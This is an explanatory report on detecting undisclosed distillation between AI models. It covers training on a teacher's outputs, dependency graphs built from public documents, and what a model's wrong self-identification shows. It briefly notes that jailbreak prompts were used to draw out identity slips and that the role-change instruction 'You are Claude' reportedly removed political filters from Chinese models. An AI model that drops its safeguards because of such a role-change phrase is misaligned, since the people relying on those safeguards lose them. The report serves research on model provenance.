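# Detecting undisclosed distillation of AI models when no public record shows it

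## What is undisclosed distillation, and what has to be shown to prove it?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to pass abilities from a large, expensive model to a smaller or cheaper one. Where two companies are involved, the provider is the company that runs the teacher and serves its outputs, and the developer is the company that trains the student.

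Distillation is undisclosed, and hard to prove, when no public document by the developer records it. Detecting it became a pressing problem in 2026, after accusations against Chinese AI companies, including those in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot, reported in Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Much distillation is disclosed, in China and elsewhere. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found many ways of using American models' output to train domestic ones.

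### From prompts to a trained student

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends a large set of prompts to a teacher model and stores each answer with its prompt. The developer then fine-tunes its own model on these pairs, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. In the notation of *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the teacher T returns an answer yᵢ = T(xᵢ) for each prompt xᵢ, and fine-tuning the base student S₀ on all N pairs produces the distilled student S.

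A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so as to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_S\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer to prompt i, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. The sum shrinks as the student gives more probability to the tokens in the teacher's answer. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the teacher answers that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408. Besides the number 408, the student learns to split 24 into 20 and 4 and to phrase the working as the teacher did. Tests of finished models check for traces of such learned methods and phrasing.

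In classical distillation, the student learned to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, including the relative probabilities of answers the teacher did not give (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). Companies selling closed models normally give customers text but not access to that distribution. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, describes fine-tuning on teacher-written text as the dominant method under that constraint. Disputes between companies are therefore mostly about the use of that text.

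### What the teacher can contribute

Besides final answers, a developer can take a teacher's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Traces make good training material because they show a method as well as a result, and many providers hide them for that reason. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes prompts designed to extract them anyway. A developer can also give the teacher a finished answer and ask it to write out the reasoning that might have led there, a technique that Anthropic reports having seen. A student can still be trained on this reasoning, even though it is a reconstruction.

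The teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student attempts a problem several times, the teacher (or a scoring rule built from the teacher's answers) rates the attempts, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. This is called on-policy distillation. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary fine-tuning because the feedback is on the student's own answers. In one variant, the developer trains a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, then rewards the student for answers that the second model classifies as the teacher's. A capable grader is most useful when answers are hard to check. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language without breaking its features.

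Finally, the teacher can filter a large set of candidate training data by marking duplicates, errors and poor writing for removal. The student then trains on the rest.

Training on a teacher's answers or traces puts the teacher's own words into the student's training set. In grading and filtering, the teacher only influences which text is selected. The student trains on its own words when the teacher grades, and on other people's when the teacher filters. Some cases are mixed. A teacher that rewrites a flawed document instead of deleting it contributes text. A teacher that invents practice problems contributes the questions, but the student writes the answers that training rewards.

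This difference largely determines what anyone can detect afterwards. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) warn in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* that filtering and judging leave little or no trace in a model's weights, so outsiders may never learn of them unless the developer discloses them. Their warning also covers synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. For synthetic data, this is too pessimistic in the simplest case, because Rawat and colleagues identified the teacher in controlled experiments where the last stage of training used one teacher's answers. They left pipelines with several teachers in several roles to future work, though those are probably closer to what large companies do.

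Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that people now also apply "distillation" to teachers that serve only as judges or verifiers. A judge's score is at least an output that enters the training. Calling it distillation when a model only judges whether a web page is junk stretches the term, and an accuser who relies on that broader meaning should say so.

### Ordinary practice and forbidden practice

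Distillation is not improper in itself. Leading companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic says in the same post that makes its accusations. CNAS cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models, and OpenAI, which offers distillation tools to business customers. A licence can also allow one company to distill another's model, typically when the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to use. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that Olmo draws on a mix of open and closed models. He also quotes Elon Musk, who answered "Partly" in court when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had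 distilled from OpenAI.

The big providers forbid only some kinds of training on outputs. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) bar individual users from using "Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement has the same rule with two exceptions. Customers may train models that classify or organise data, provided they keep those models to themselves, and may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using the service, or attempting to use it, "to train competing AI models" without express approval. Both companies assign ownership of outputs to the customer, so a customer can own a text and still be contractually barred from training a rival model on it. None of these clauses spells out when a model competes.

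Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives both safety and commercial reasons for the rule. A student model trained on Claude's outputs does not come with Claude's safety measures, and Anthropic cannot monitor how others deploy it. Anthropic also does not want to subsidize its competitors. According to Interconnects, providers have largely not enforced the rule.

Whether distillation was disclosed is a separate question from whether it was allowed. A developer can distill under a permissive licence and never mention it, or breach a provider's terms and describe the method in a published paper. Detection provides evidence about whether distillation happened, but whether it was allowed depends on the teacher model and the terms under which the developer had access to it.

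### The missing edge

A dependency graph maps models and datasets, with a link, called an edge, wherever one helped to make another. Adhikesaven and colleagues build such graphs from official public documents. In their graphs, a direct dependency is anything that affected a model's training or weights, including filters. They apply this rule recursively, so whatever shaped a filter counts too. An evaluation model that only guided the developers' decisions is an indirect dependency.

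The graph helps when it is unclear whether a model counts as "distilled". Lambert, in Interconnects, imagines a developer that uses a GPT model to write training data for a small tool that turns PDFs into clean text. The developer runs the tool over a great many documents and trains a new model from scratch on the result. The tool is plainly distilled from GPT, but saying the same of the new model seems a stretch, because it learned from documents that people wrote and the tool transcribed. A reader of the graph doesn't have to decide, because the edges run from GPT to the tool's training data, to the tool, to the cleaned text, to the new model, and the reader can see how remote the influence is.

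A graph of this sort contains only dependencies stated in public documents. Adhikesaven and colleagues call the result a lower bound and caution that a model may seem to have few dependencies simply because its developer published little. Undisclosed distillation is a real dependency that is missing from the graph. The graph looks the same whether the developer didn't disclose a teacher model or never used one, so evidence of undisclosed distillation has to come from somewhere else.

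### Four claims inside one accusation

"Company B distilled company A's model" sounds like a single assertion. It usually bundles four:

1. Collection: somebody gathered the teacher's outputs in bulk.
2. Identity: the somebody was the company named.
3. Use: those outputs went into the training of a particular model.
4. Effect: they made a material difference to that model.

An invented case shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. A provider, Alder, finds that 300 accounts have put two million maths problems to its model and received worked solutions. It accuses a rival, Birch, of distilling the solutions into a new model, Birch-2. The collection is a fact, but the accounts might belong to a data broker that has no dealings with Birch, which would make the identity claim false. If Birch's engineers did run the accounts, they might have used the solutions only to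 measure how far behind Alder they were, or to train a prototype that the company later dropped. In either case, Birch-2 would not have been trained on them. Even if it was, it might have turned out just as good without them if they were a small part of its maths data and the rest covered the same ground.

Birch could also have trained Birch-2 on Alder's outputs without ever using Alder's service, by buying the solutions from the broker. Even a perfect test of the finished model would then show that it was trained on those outputs, but not who collected them.

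How many of the four an accuser must prove depends on the charge. A customer breaches Anthropic's terms by accessing the service to train a competitor, even if the training produces nothing useful. Sokhansanj argues that such a breach is not theft, since distillers generally receive only what any account holder could get, and that the more serious legal question concerns false identities and the evasion of blocks. That question depends only on collection and identity. To show that a rival's abilities came from someone else's model, an accuser must establish use and effect, whoever did the collecting. Effect is the hardest of the four to prove.

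### Who holds the evidence

The company that served a model's outputs holds the evidence that someone collected them. CNAS groups what a provider can see into prompt content, account identity, network origin, and behaviour over time. Often the provider is not the company that made the model. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon holds records of that use, and it promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with model makers. If a collector spreads requests over several hosts, each host has only part of the evidence. The public sees none of it unless a provider publishes it.

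Evidence of who sent the requests is spread across several parties. The provider has payment details, internet addresses and request metadata. If the requests came through a transfer station, which is a reseller or proxy that passes them on and hides who sent them, the station may be the only outside party that knows its customer's name. The accused company knows what its own staff did.

The best evidence that a model's answers were used in training is the developer's own datasets and its logs of which data went into which run. The provider's records end when an answer leaves its servers, so it can only infer what happened next, for instance from the timing of a rival's release. Use in training is the only claim on which the public can gather its own evidence, because outsiders can examine a model once it is released, and more thoroughly if the developer has published its weights. Such tests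 work best when the teacher's text was in the training set.

CNAS points out that measuring distillation's effect directly would mean training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and at full scale the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer could make the comparison, and may already have smaller ones from development, but has little reason to show them to an accuser. That leaves indirect arguments. CNAS reasons that competitive firms would not sustain large data-collection campaigns that brought them no benefit. This is fair evidence that the firms expected a benefit, but weak evidence of how much any given model gained. CNAS also notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation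 would produce that pattern, but so would a developer's decision to focus scarce computing power on commercially valuable skills.

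## How far can public documents trace which models helped train which?

Even developers who are open about their methods scatter the details across several documents. A technical report may describe how a team made its training data without naming the exact datasets, which appear only in a configuration file. The model that generated one of those datasets may be named only on the dataset's page. Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth, a system of AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Code, to read public documents and combine these details into dependency graphs.

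### How ModSleuth builds a graph

ModSleuth starts with one released model and gathers its official documents, including technical reports, release blogs, code, and the pages that describe models and datasets on sites such as Hugging Face (model cards and dataset cards). It leaves out unverified claims by third parties. It then groups the documents by topic, such as a single training stage, so that the agents can read them in manageable batches.

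Next, ModSleuth works out which names refer to the same thing. A paper may mention "Olmo 3 32B" while the code points to one particular checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Merging the two names could be a mistake, but treating them as unrelated would lose the link between them. ModSleuth arranges names in a hierarchy, from the model family down through size and training stage to a specific release. It attaches each claim at the most specific level that the evidence supports, so if a paper mentions only the family, the claim applies only to the family. Datasets are harder to match because developers often refer to them by internal names or use only part of them.

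After resolving the names, ModSleuth rereads each batch and records the edges. Each edge has a plain-language description, a coarse label such as "generated by" or "filtered by", and supporting excerpts from the documents. A model that wrote maths problems and graded answers gets a separate entry for each job. ModSleuth rejects edges that lack evidence or involve a name it could not resolve. It merges accounts of the same relationship from different documents and flags conflicting accounts. An audit stage examines the conflicts, and people decide the remaining cases.

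Finally, ModSleuth repeats the whole process on each model and dataset it has discovered, which lets it find ancestors that the original release doesn't mention. For example, a developer may name the tool that turned scanned pages into text for its training data, but will rarely describe what that tool was trained on.

Tracing indirect dependencies, which only guide the developers' decisions, requires a rule for which ones to count. ModSleuth counts a published recipe if the team explicitly adopted it, but not baseline comparisons or ordinary citations. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that current AI agents extract the information well, but that deciding what counts as a dependency and matching names is harder.

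### Results on four open releases

ModSleuth recovered 1,060 verified edges from four releases with unusually full documentation. Several general-purpose AI systems got the same task in a single prompt, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, recovered 314.

| Release | Developer | Verified edges, ModSleuth | Verified edges, GPT-5.5 Pro | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | 305 | 59 | 8 hops |
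| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 613 | 156 | 5 hops |
| DR Tulu | University of Washington, Ai2 and others | 44 | 46 | 2 hops |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 98 | 53 | 3 hops |

Nearly all the lead comes from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers used many intermediate datasets, generators and filters. On DR Tulu, which has a short history, GPT-5.5 Pro did slightly better.

The figure of 1,060 counts only the upstream links that ModSleuth found for each release while investigating that release. Including links for each release that it found while investigating the other three raises the total to 1,654. The merged graph has 2,526 nodes (1,443 datasets and 1,083 models) and 9,112 edges, but most of those edges involve relatives, such as earlier models in the same family, that did not feed into any of the four releases.

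Of the 1,654 edges, only 28 record that a developer built one model from another's weights. Another 350 record an operation on training data, such as generating, rewriting or filtering it. Most of the rest link a model to a dataset it trained on or to something that guided its evaluation. In these releases, models influence one another far more through data than through copied weights. However, the 350 data operations include some that are not distillation, such as filtering training data or removing test questions from it.

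### Checking the edges

Nobody has a complete list of any large model's dependencies to compare these graphs with. Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to compile small ones by hand, but many hours of work on even a single model did not produce a reasonably exhaustive list. They therefore cannot estimate what share of the declared dependencies ModSleuth misses. Instead, they count only the edges that a language model marks as verified. For the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the evidence cited for each edge, searched the web for corroboration, and marked the edge as verified, refuted or unclear. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same for the larger total of 1,654.

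This check could miss errors because Claude models both extracted and verified the edges, and the researchers acknowledge that a shared misreading could pass twice. They don't report how many edges were refuted, so it is unclear how often ModSleuth proposes a false one. Counting edges also rewards splitting datasets into smaller parts. SmolLM3's configuration files list its web text by language and its code by programming language, and a system that records each part separately scores higher than one that records the whole dataset once. ModSleuth clearly traces dependencies further than a single prompt does, but the edge counts don't show that it found three times as many dependencies that matter. The researchers also didn't test an expert working with a general-purpose agent, a combination that might narrow the gap.

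The individual edges are easier to trust than the totals, because each comes with excerpts that a sceptical reader can look up.

### Models that the final card leaves out

SmolLM3's model card lists FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, among its training data. According to FineMath's card, its makers chose the pages with a classifier, a small model that sorts text. The classifier was trained on educational-value ratings from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, according to its own card. Llama's ratings therefore influenced which pages were used to train SmolLM3, although SmolLM3's card does not name Llama as a source.

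On this evidence, the classifier is a student of Llama, but SmolLM3 is not. Meta's Llama 3 licence forbids using the model's output to improve other large language models. Adhikesaven and colleagues leave open whether that clause covers ratings used to train a filter.

Some details of how other models helped train Olmo 3 appear only in its code. The paper mentions Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as a judge. The training scripts show that it judged answers to prompts with no single checkable answer, and so influenced which answers training rewarded. Another script lists datasets of paired answers, one preferred to the other, whose file names show that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were among the generators. Across the whole graph, 23.5% of edges rest on code alone and 30.5% on technical reports alone, compared with 7.3% on Hugging Face cards alone, so an auditor who reads only the cards will miss more than half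 of the edges.

Some teacher models contribute through shared datasets. The preference data for Tulu 3, an earlier family of Ai2 models, include answers from models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and others, and no single model card lists all of these models. A developer who uses such a dataset is training partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude.

An omission also need not be deliberate. When Adhikesaven and colleagues discussed their findings with the models' developers, some had not known about dependencies in their own work. Other developers had been careful about dependencies. Ai2, for example, rebuilt several Llama-based data recipes for Olmo 3 with Qwen models, which have more permissive licences, and removed samples involving Llama from an Nvidia dataset it used.

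### From DR Tulu to Claude

The model DR Tulu answers research questions by searching for sources and writing a report with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) write in *DR Tulu* that they fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 worked examples and then trained it further with automatic grading. The only teacher they name for these examples in the main text is GPT-5, which wrote the reasoning, search requests and final answers.

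According to an appendix, the developers used a second source, records of past runs (called traces) from Ai2 ScholarQA, a service that answers scientific questions from published papers. ScholarQA collects all its papers before it starts writing, whereas DR Tulu had to learn to search, read and search again. To convert the traces to this pattern, the developers had GPT-4.1 write a search query for each section of a ScholarQA answer. They interleaved these queries with the retrieved papers and the reasoning from ScholarQA's plan, and put the final answer at the end.

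These examples account for 1,000 of the 16,052 in the paper's breakdown, or about 6%. They are unusually long, so they make up about 11% of the words. The appendix does not name the model that wrote the ScholarQA answers. A table of test results elsewhere in the paper lists "Ai2 ScholarQA - Claude Sonnet", but that is the system the developers tested, which may not be the one that produced the traces.

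The next link is in Ai2's documentation for the ScholarQA software, which lists Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the default model for generating answers. From this, Adhikesaven and colleagues infer a chain from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to ScholarQA to DR Tulu. This example appears outside their main text, where all the worked examples trace back to OpenAI's models.

The documented default shows only what the software would normally do when the documentation was written. Someone could have changed the setting before the software produced these 1,000 answers, so the documentation doesn't establish what it did then.

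ScholarQA launched in January 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.5, according to infoDOCKET's *New Experimental AI-Based Research Tool for Literature Reviews* (2025), and Ai2 (2025) announced the move to 3.7 on March 5. Any traces from the first six weeks would come from the older model. The software's documentation is inconsistent, since the sample configuration still lists 3.5. Anyone who runs the software can also choose a different model, and GPT-4o is the fallback.

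Still, the traces probably came from the public service rather than someone's customised copy, because several of DR Tulu's developers work at Ai2, which runs ScholarQA. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public service was using Claude 3.7 at the time of writing, and all the evidence about that service points to some Claude Sonnet model as its main generator. Claude therefore probably wrote most of these answers, but the version is uncertain. Under ModSleuth's own naming rule, the edge should start at "Claude Sonnet", not "Claude Sonnet 3.7".

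The developers could probably answer the question from their own files. The ScholarQA software saves a trace of every run, including each step's result and cost, and these traces are better evidence than a setting because they record what happened.

Published training data can raise a similar doubt. The model card, rl-research's *DR Tulu SFT 8B*, names Qwen3-8B as the starting model and refers readers to the dataset and the paper for other details. But the collection page, rl-research's *DR Tulu*, lists 13,100 rows of fine-tuning data, about 3,000 fewer than the paper reports. There may be a simple explanation, such as a later clean-up, but without one an outsider cannot assume that the public file is exactly what the model trained on. Adhikesaven and colleagues note a case in which the data released for reproducing one Olmo 3 model changed after training, when a placeholder replaced some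 redacted documents.

### How complete ordinary records are

The four releases in the ModSleuth study are among the best documented anywhere. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) examines more ordinary records of small models and models derived from others, using 191,375 Hugging Face repositories and 2,214 research papers. Of the repositories, 53.5% have the field for an upstream model filled in. Of the papers, 26.9% contain no usable information about what the model came from, and another 21.9% contain only a weak clue.

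Even when a document names a model family, the name may not help much. Lu and colleagues point out that it may refer to the model the developers started from, a teacher, a baseline for comparison, or just background. When an expert checked 200 of the paper records, 79% had enough information to place the model in a broad family, but only 28% had strict evidence for one main upstream family. Lu and colleagues designed this check to test their coding rules, so 28% is not an estimate for papers in general. But the gap suggests that documents are much better at showing which models are loosely related than at showing exactly how they are related.

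Public records are probably worse for distillation than these figures imply. Many of the models in the study are adapted or compressed versions of another model, and their developers usually have no reason to hide the original. Developers who distill a model may have a reason to hide the teacher, since it may be a competitor's product whose terms forbid such training.

Other researchers trace datasets instead of models. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers more than 120 public datasets used to train models after their initial training. It includes an interactive map of which datasets derive from which, which lets users break a combined dataset down into its sources. This can help trace a teacher model's answers when they have passed through several collections before a developer downloads them. But the project selects popular public datasets,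 so a company's private training data would not appear.

### Declared and true dependencies

ModSleuth finds only declared dependencies, so its graph is a poor basis for comparing developers. It shows 465 ancestors for Nemotron 3 Super and 17 for DR Tulu. Some of that difference comes from Nvidia's much more elaborate training process, but some reflects how much each team and its suppliers published. Developers that disclose less therefore appear to have fewer dependencies than more open ones.

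An open developer's graph has the same problem upstream. ModSleuth found that Qwen models directly contributed to the training of 167 other models and datasets, but it can trace Qwen's own history only as far as Alibaba has described it. If a Qwen model had an undisclosed teacher, the graph would omit that teacher from the ancestry of every model and dataset downstream.

The invented companies from the previous section illustrate the limits of reading documents. Suppose that Birch did train Birch-2 on worked solutions from Alder's model. If Birch's report names the dataset, and the dataset's card names Alder's model, ModSleuth can find the edge by combining the two documents, even if nobody has done so before. If the report mentions only "synthetic maths data", the graph has a dataset with no known author. Another document may identify the source. In a small example of this, DR Tulu's main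 text refers to a language model that scored the quality of prompts, and the appendix identifies it as GPT-5. If no document identifies the source, investigators can still ask Birch which model produced the data.

If Birch's documents never mention the solutions, even a more capable agent would find nothing. A public accusation by Alder would not add an edge to ModSleuth's graph either, because ModSleuth accepts only official sources. That rule is sensible for a graph of declared dependencies, but it means the graph cannot be used to determine whether an accusation is true.

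When a developer's documents don't mention a teacher model, the significance of that omission depends on how much else the developer has published. If a team releases its full training data and the scripts that used it, outsiders can search the data for a teacher's answers, and finding none is real evidence that no teacher was used, provided that the release is complete. If a team publishes only a summary, the absence of a teacher from it is weak evidence either way, because incomplete records are so common. Unless a law requires disclosure, developers decide how much to publish.

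Public documents are still useful in a dispute over undisclosed distillation because they can reveal an innocent explanation. Suppose a behavioural test suggests that a model learned from Claude. If the developer has declared using a public dataset that contains Claude's answers, that dataset may explain the result. An investigator should check for such explanations before concluding that the developer collected the answers in secret.

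## What does it show when a model names or resembles another model?

Public suspicion of distillation often begins with a chat in which a new model gives a rival's name as its own. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. DeepSeek V3's reasoning included the words "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly." Antipov (2026) reported in *Секретный промпт превращает китайский ИИ в честного американского диссидента* that two newer models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, called themselves Claude in some conversations.

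Distillation can cause a model to identify itself as another model. If a developer's collected answers from Claude include "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic" and nobody removes them, fine-tuning on those answers makes the student model more likely to write that sentence. But the sentence can also have several other causes.

### Other sources of a wrong name

The main rival explanation is that the model learned this behavior from web text. People have posted many chatbot answers online, and developers collect web pages for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model trained on many pages where an AI assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT may call itself ChatGPT too, even if its developer never sent ChatGPT a prompt. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a larger survey on the same forum, reports that almost every early assistant named OpenAI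 as its maker. Later models had more assistants to imitate. Antipov also reports that the instruction "You are Claude" removed political filters from Chinese models. Web text could explain this too, since much of it describes how Claude behaves.

The name can also come from outside the model. A company that hosts a model may put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and these may include a name. *Some models don't identify with their official name* left out 25 models because every available host on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, added hidden text. A service might also pass the question to a different model. Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding users' requests to Claude and presenting the results as their own models' answers, according to the Russian newspaper Ведомости (*Anthropic обвинила китайских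 ИИ-ботов в перенаправлении запросов в Claude*, 2026). If so, "I'm Claude" could be a true answer from one of those services, and it would not be evidence of how the company's own model was trained.

Sometimes the questioner supplies the name, as in "Are you Qwen?" *Who do LLMs self-identify as* found that models said yes to this question more often than to the same question about any other real model, while almost none said yes when asked about Mistral or Llama. A "yes" to a leading question is therefore poor evidence of distillation.

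### Measuring identity slips

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to measure these slips. They wrote a short factual description of each of eight models and prepared 50 questions about a model's makers, partners, technology and location. They used a tool called GPTFuzz to put the questions inside jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's trained restrictions) and to keep refining the ones that worked. GPT-4o-mini then compared the replies with the facts. The "loose" score counts any contradiction, and the "strict" score counts only replies in which the model claims to be another known model or company's product. The "hard" score also excludes prompts that contain identity-related words.

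GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious replies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. DeepSeek-V3 scored 25% on the strict measure but only 7% on the hard one, so the prompts' wording may have triggered many of its suspicious replies. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their jailbreaks use role-play or strongly steer the model.

The researchers interpret a high score as a sign of heavy distillation, but some of their results count against that. They describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet it did not score highest. Most of its replies named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, and the researchers infer that its developers had carefully curated its identity data. A developer can evidently distill from another model and still remove the wrong name.

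Base models, which have had pre-training but no fine-tuning as assistants, can score higher than the finished models built from them. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a strict score of 28.8% as a base model and 8.2% after fine-tuning. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B went from 21.1% to zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more distilled. A simpler explanation is that the other models' names came from web text, as they also suggest for one of the Qwen models, and that later training mostly replaced those names. If so, a finished model's score largely measures how well its developer taught it its own name.

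Newer work has the same difficulty. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with 12 handwritten prompts that ask about identity indirectly. One prompt asks the model to complete a museum sign about itself that begins "This creation was developed by", and others use puzzles or pictures. One Gemini model held ten conversations per prompt, asking up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions if the tested model avoided answering, and another Gemini model judged the results.

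The share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from 0% to 82% for MiniMax-M2.5. Most of the wrong answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The share fell sharply between versions of the same model, from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that better identity training may be the reason, though they have not confirmed it. These drops don't show that Moonshot or Alibaba stopped using other models' outputs.

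The style of questioning matters too. *Some models don't identify with their official name* used mostly plain questions, such as "What is your name?", and found a rate of 39% for Kimi K2.5, well below the 61% in STEMMA. Krishna and Jain call their results correlative and not concrete evidence. They acknowledge that role-play may lead models to invent answers, and that their judge was inconsistent in separating direct claims from hedged ones. They also used OpenRouter and describe no check for hidden instructions, which had led the forum survey to exclude several models, including MiniMax-M2.5.

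### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek itself has offered the web-text explanation. In January 2025, after it released its reasoning model R1, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek responded that September in the supplement to its peer-reviewed *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The supplement states that for the training data of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model on which the company built R1, "we exclusively use plain web pages and e-books, without incorporating any synthetic data".

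According to the supplement, DeepSeek noticed "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers" on some of those pages, so the base model may have learned from other companies' models "indirectly". The supplement also states that DeepSeek "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" during the cooldown phase, the last part of pre-training, and that all the data in that phase occurred naturally and came from web crawling.

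This statement covers only pre-training, not the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-V3, some of which DeepSeek reused for R1. In the sentence about the cooldown phase, the company denies only intentional use. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers separately told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

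The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team made the first reasoning examples for R1. An earlier model, R1-Zero, generated them, and human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The preprint does not name this language model, but it names DeepSeek-V3 as the model used in a similar step, so V3 is the most likely candidate.

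DeepSeek did not publish the training data with the paper, so outsiders cannot check this account directly. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told the magazine that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI examples. He thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. The replications are only indirect evidence about whether DeepSeek used them.

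The base-model scores make DeepSeek's explanation plausible, because Meta's and Alibaba's base models also gave other companies' names. But they don't explain why the finished DeepSeek-V3 still scored 25% when the finished Qwen 2.5 72B scored zero. DeepSeek may have done less to teach its model its own name, or chatbot answers may have entered its fine-tuning data.

### Claude's own wrong names

Claude also misidentifies itself, sometimes as a Chinese model. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one Chinese prompt as ChatGPT and another as DeepSeek. In *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. It did so at about the same rate on Anthropic's own service as through OpenRouter or Amazon, so a reseller's hidden instructions are an unlikely cause. In *Data Explorer*, which presents measurements by the model-access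 company ZenMux, Opus 4.8 identified itself correctly 67% of the time in Chinese and 100% in German.

Some of these answers named Alibaba's Qwen. The blog post *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* concludes that the public evidence proves only that Claude misidentified itself, not whether Anthropic trained it on Qwen's outputs. Chinese web text is an obvious alternative source of the name, since an assistant quoted there is more likely to be Chinese. Anyone who accepts that explanation for Claude has to consider the equivalent one for DeepSeek and Kimi.

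Wrong names are also common. The larger survey asked 190 models short questions in eight languages, sampling each answer five times. It used no system prompt and screened hosts for hidden text. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, and about 8% of all answers contained one. The median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers. A single screenshot of a model giving a wrong name is therefore very weak evidence of distillation.

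A wrong name is more informative when a model gives it consistently. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 misidentified themselves, they named Claude 95–100% of the time. The model Perceptron Mk1 misidentified itself in 88% of answers but used more than a dozen names. Consistent names sometimes fit a model's known history. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which Lambert traces largely to Chinese teachers, tend to name Qwen or ChatGPT. The Kimi pattern is a reasonable ground for suspecting Claude in particular as a source, but it cannot show whether Moonshot collected Claude's answers itself or got them from public data.

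### Similar answers and shared style

A model may also resemble another in how it answers. Lee and colleagues had a language model compare other models' answers with GPT-4o's for style, logic and content, and rate their similarity from 1 to 5. Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, close to the 4.24 of an earlier GPT-4o version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.74. On maths problems alone, Qwen 2.5 72B scored higher than the earlier GPT-4o, so a higher score did not always mean that a model was more closely related to GPT-4o.

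To validate the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data. On one set of prompts its score rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. The score does respond to imitation, but this test used prompts on which the student had trained. A harder check comes from models that DeepSeek openly distilled from R1:

| Model | Compared with | Similarity on maths problems |
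|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1-preview | 4.68 |
| OpenAI o1 | OpenAI o1-preview | 4.50 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.78 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.25 |

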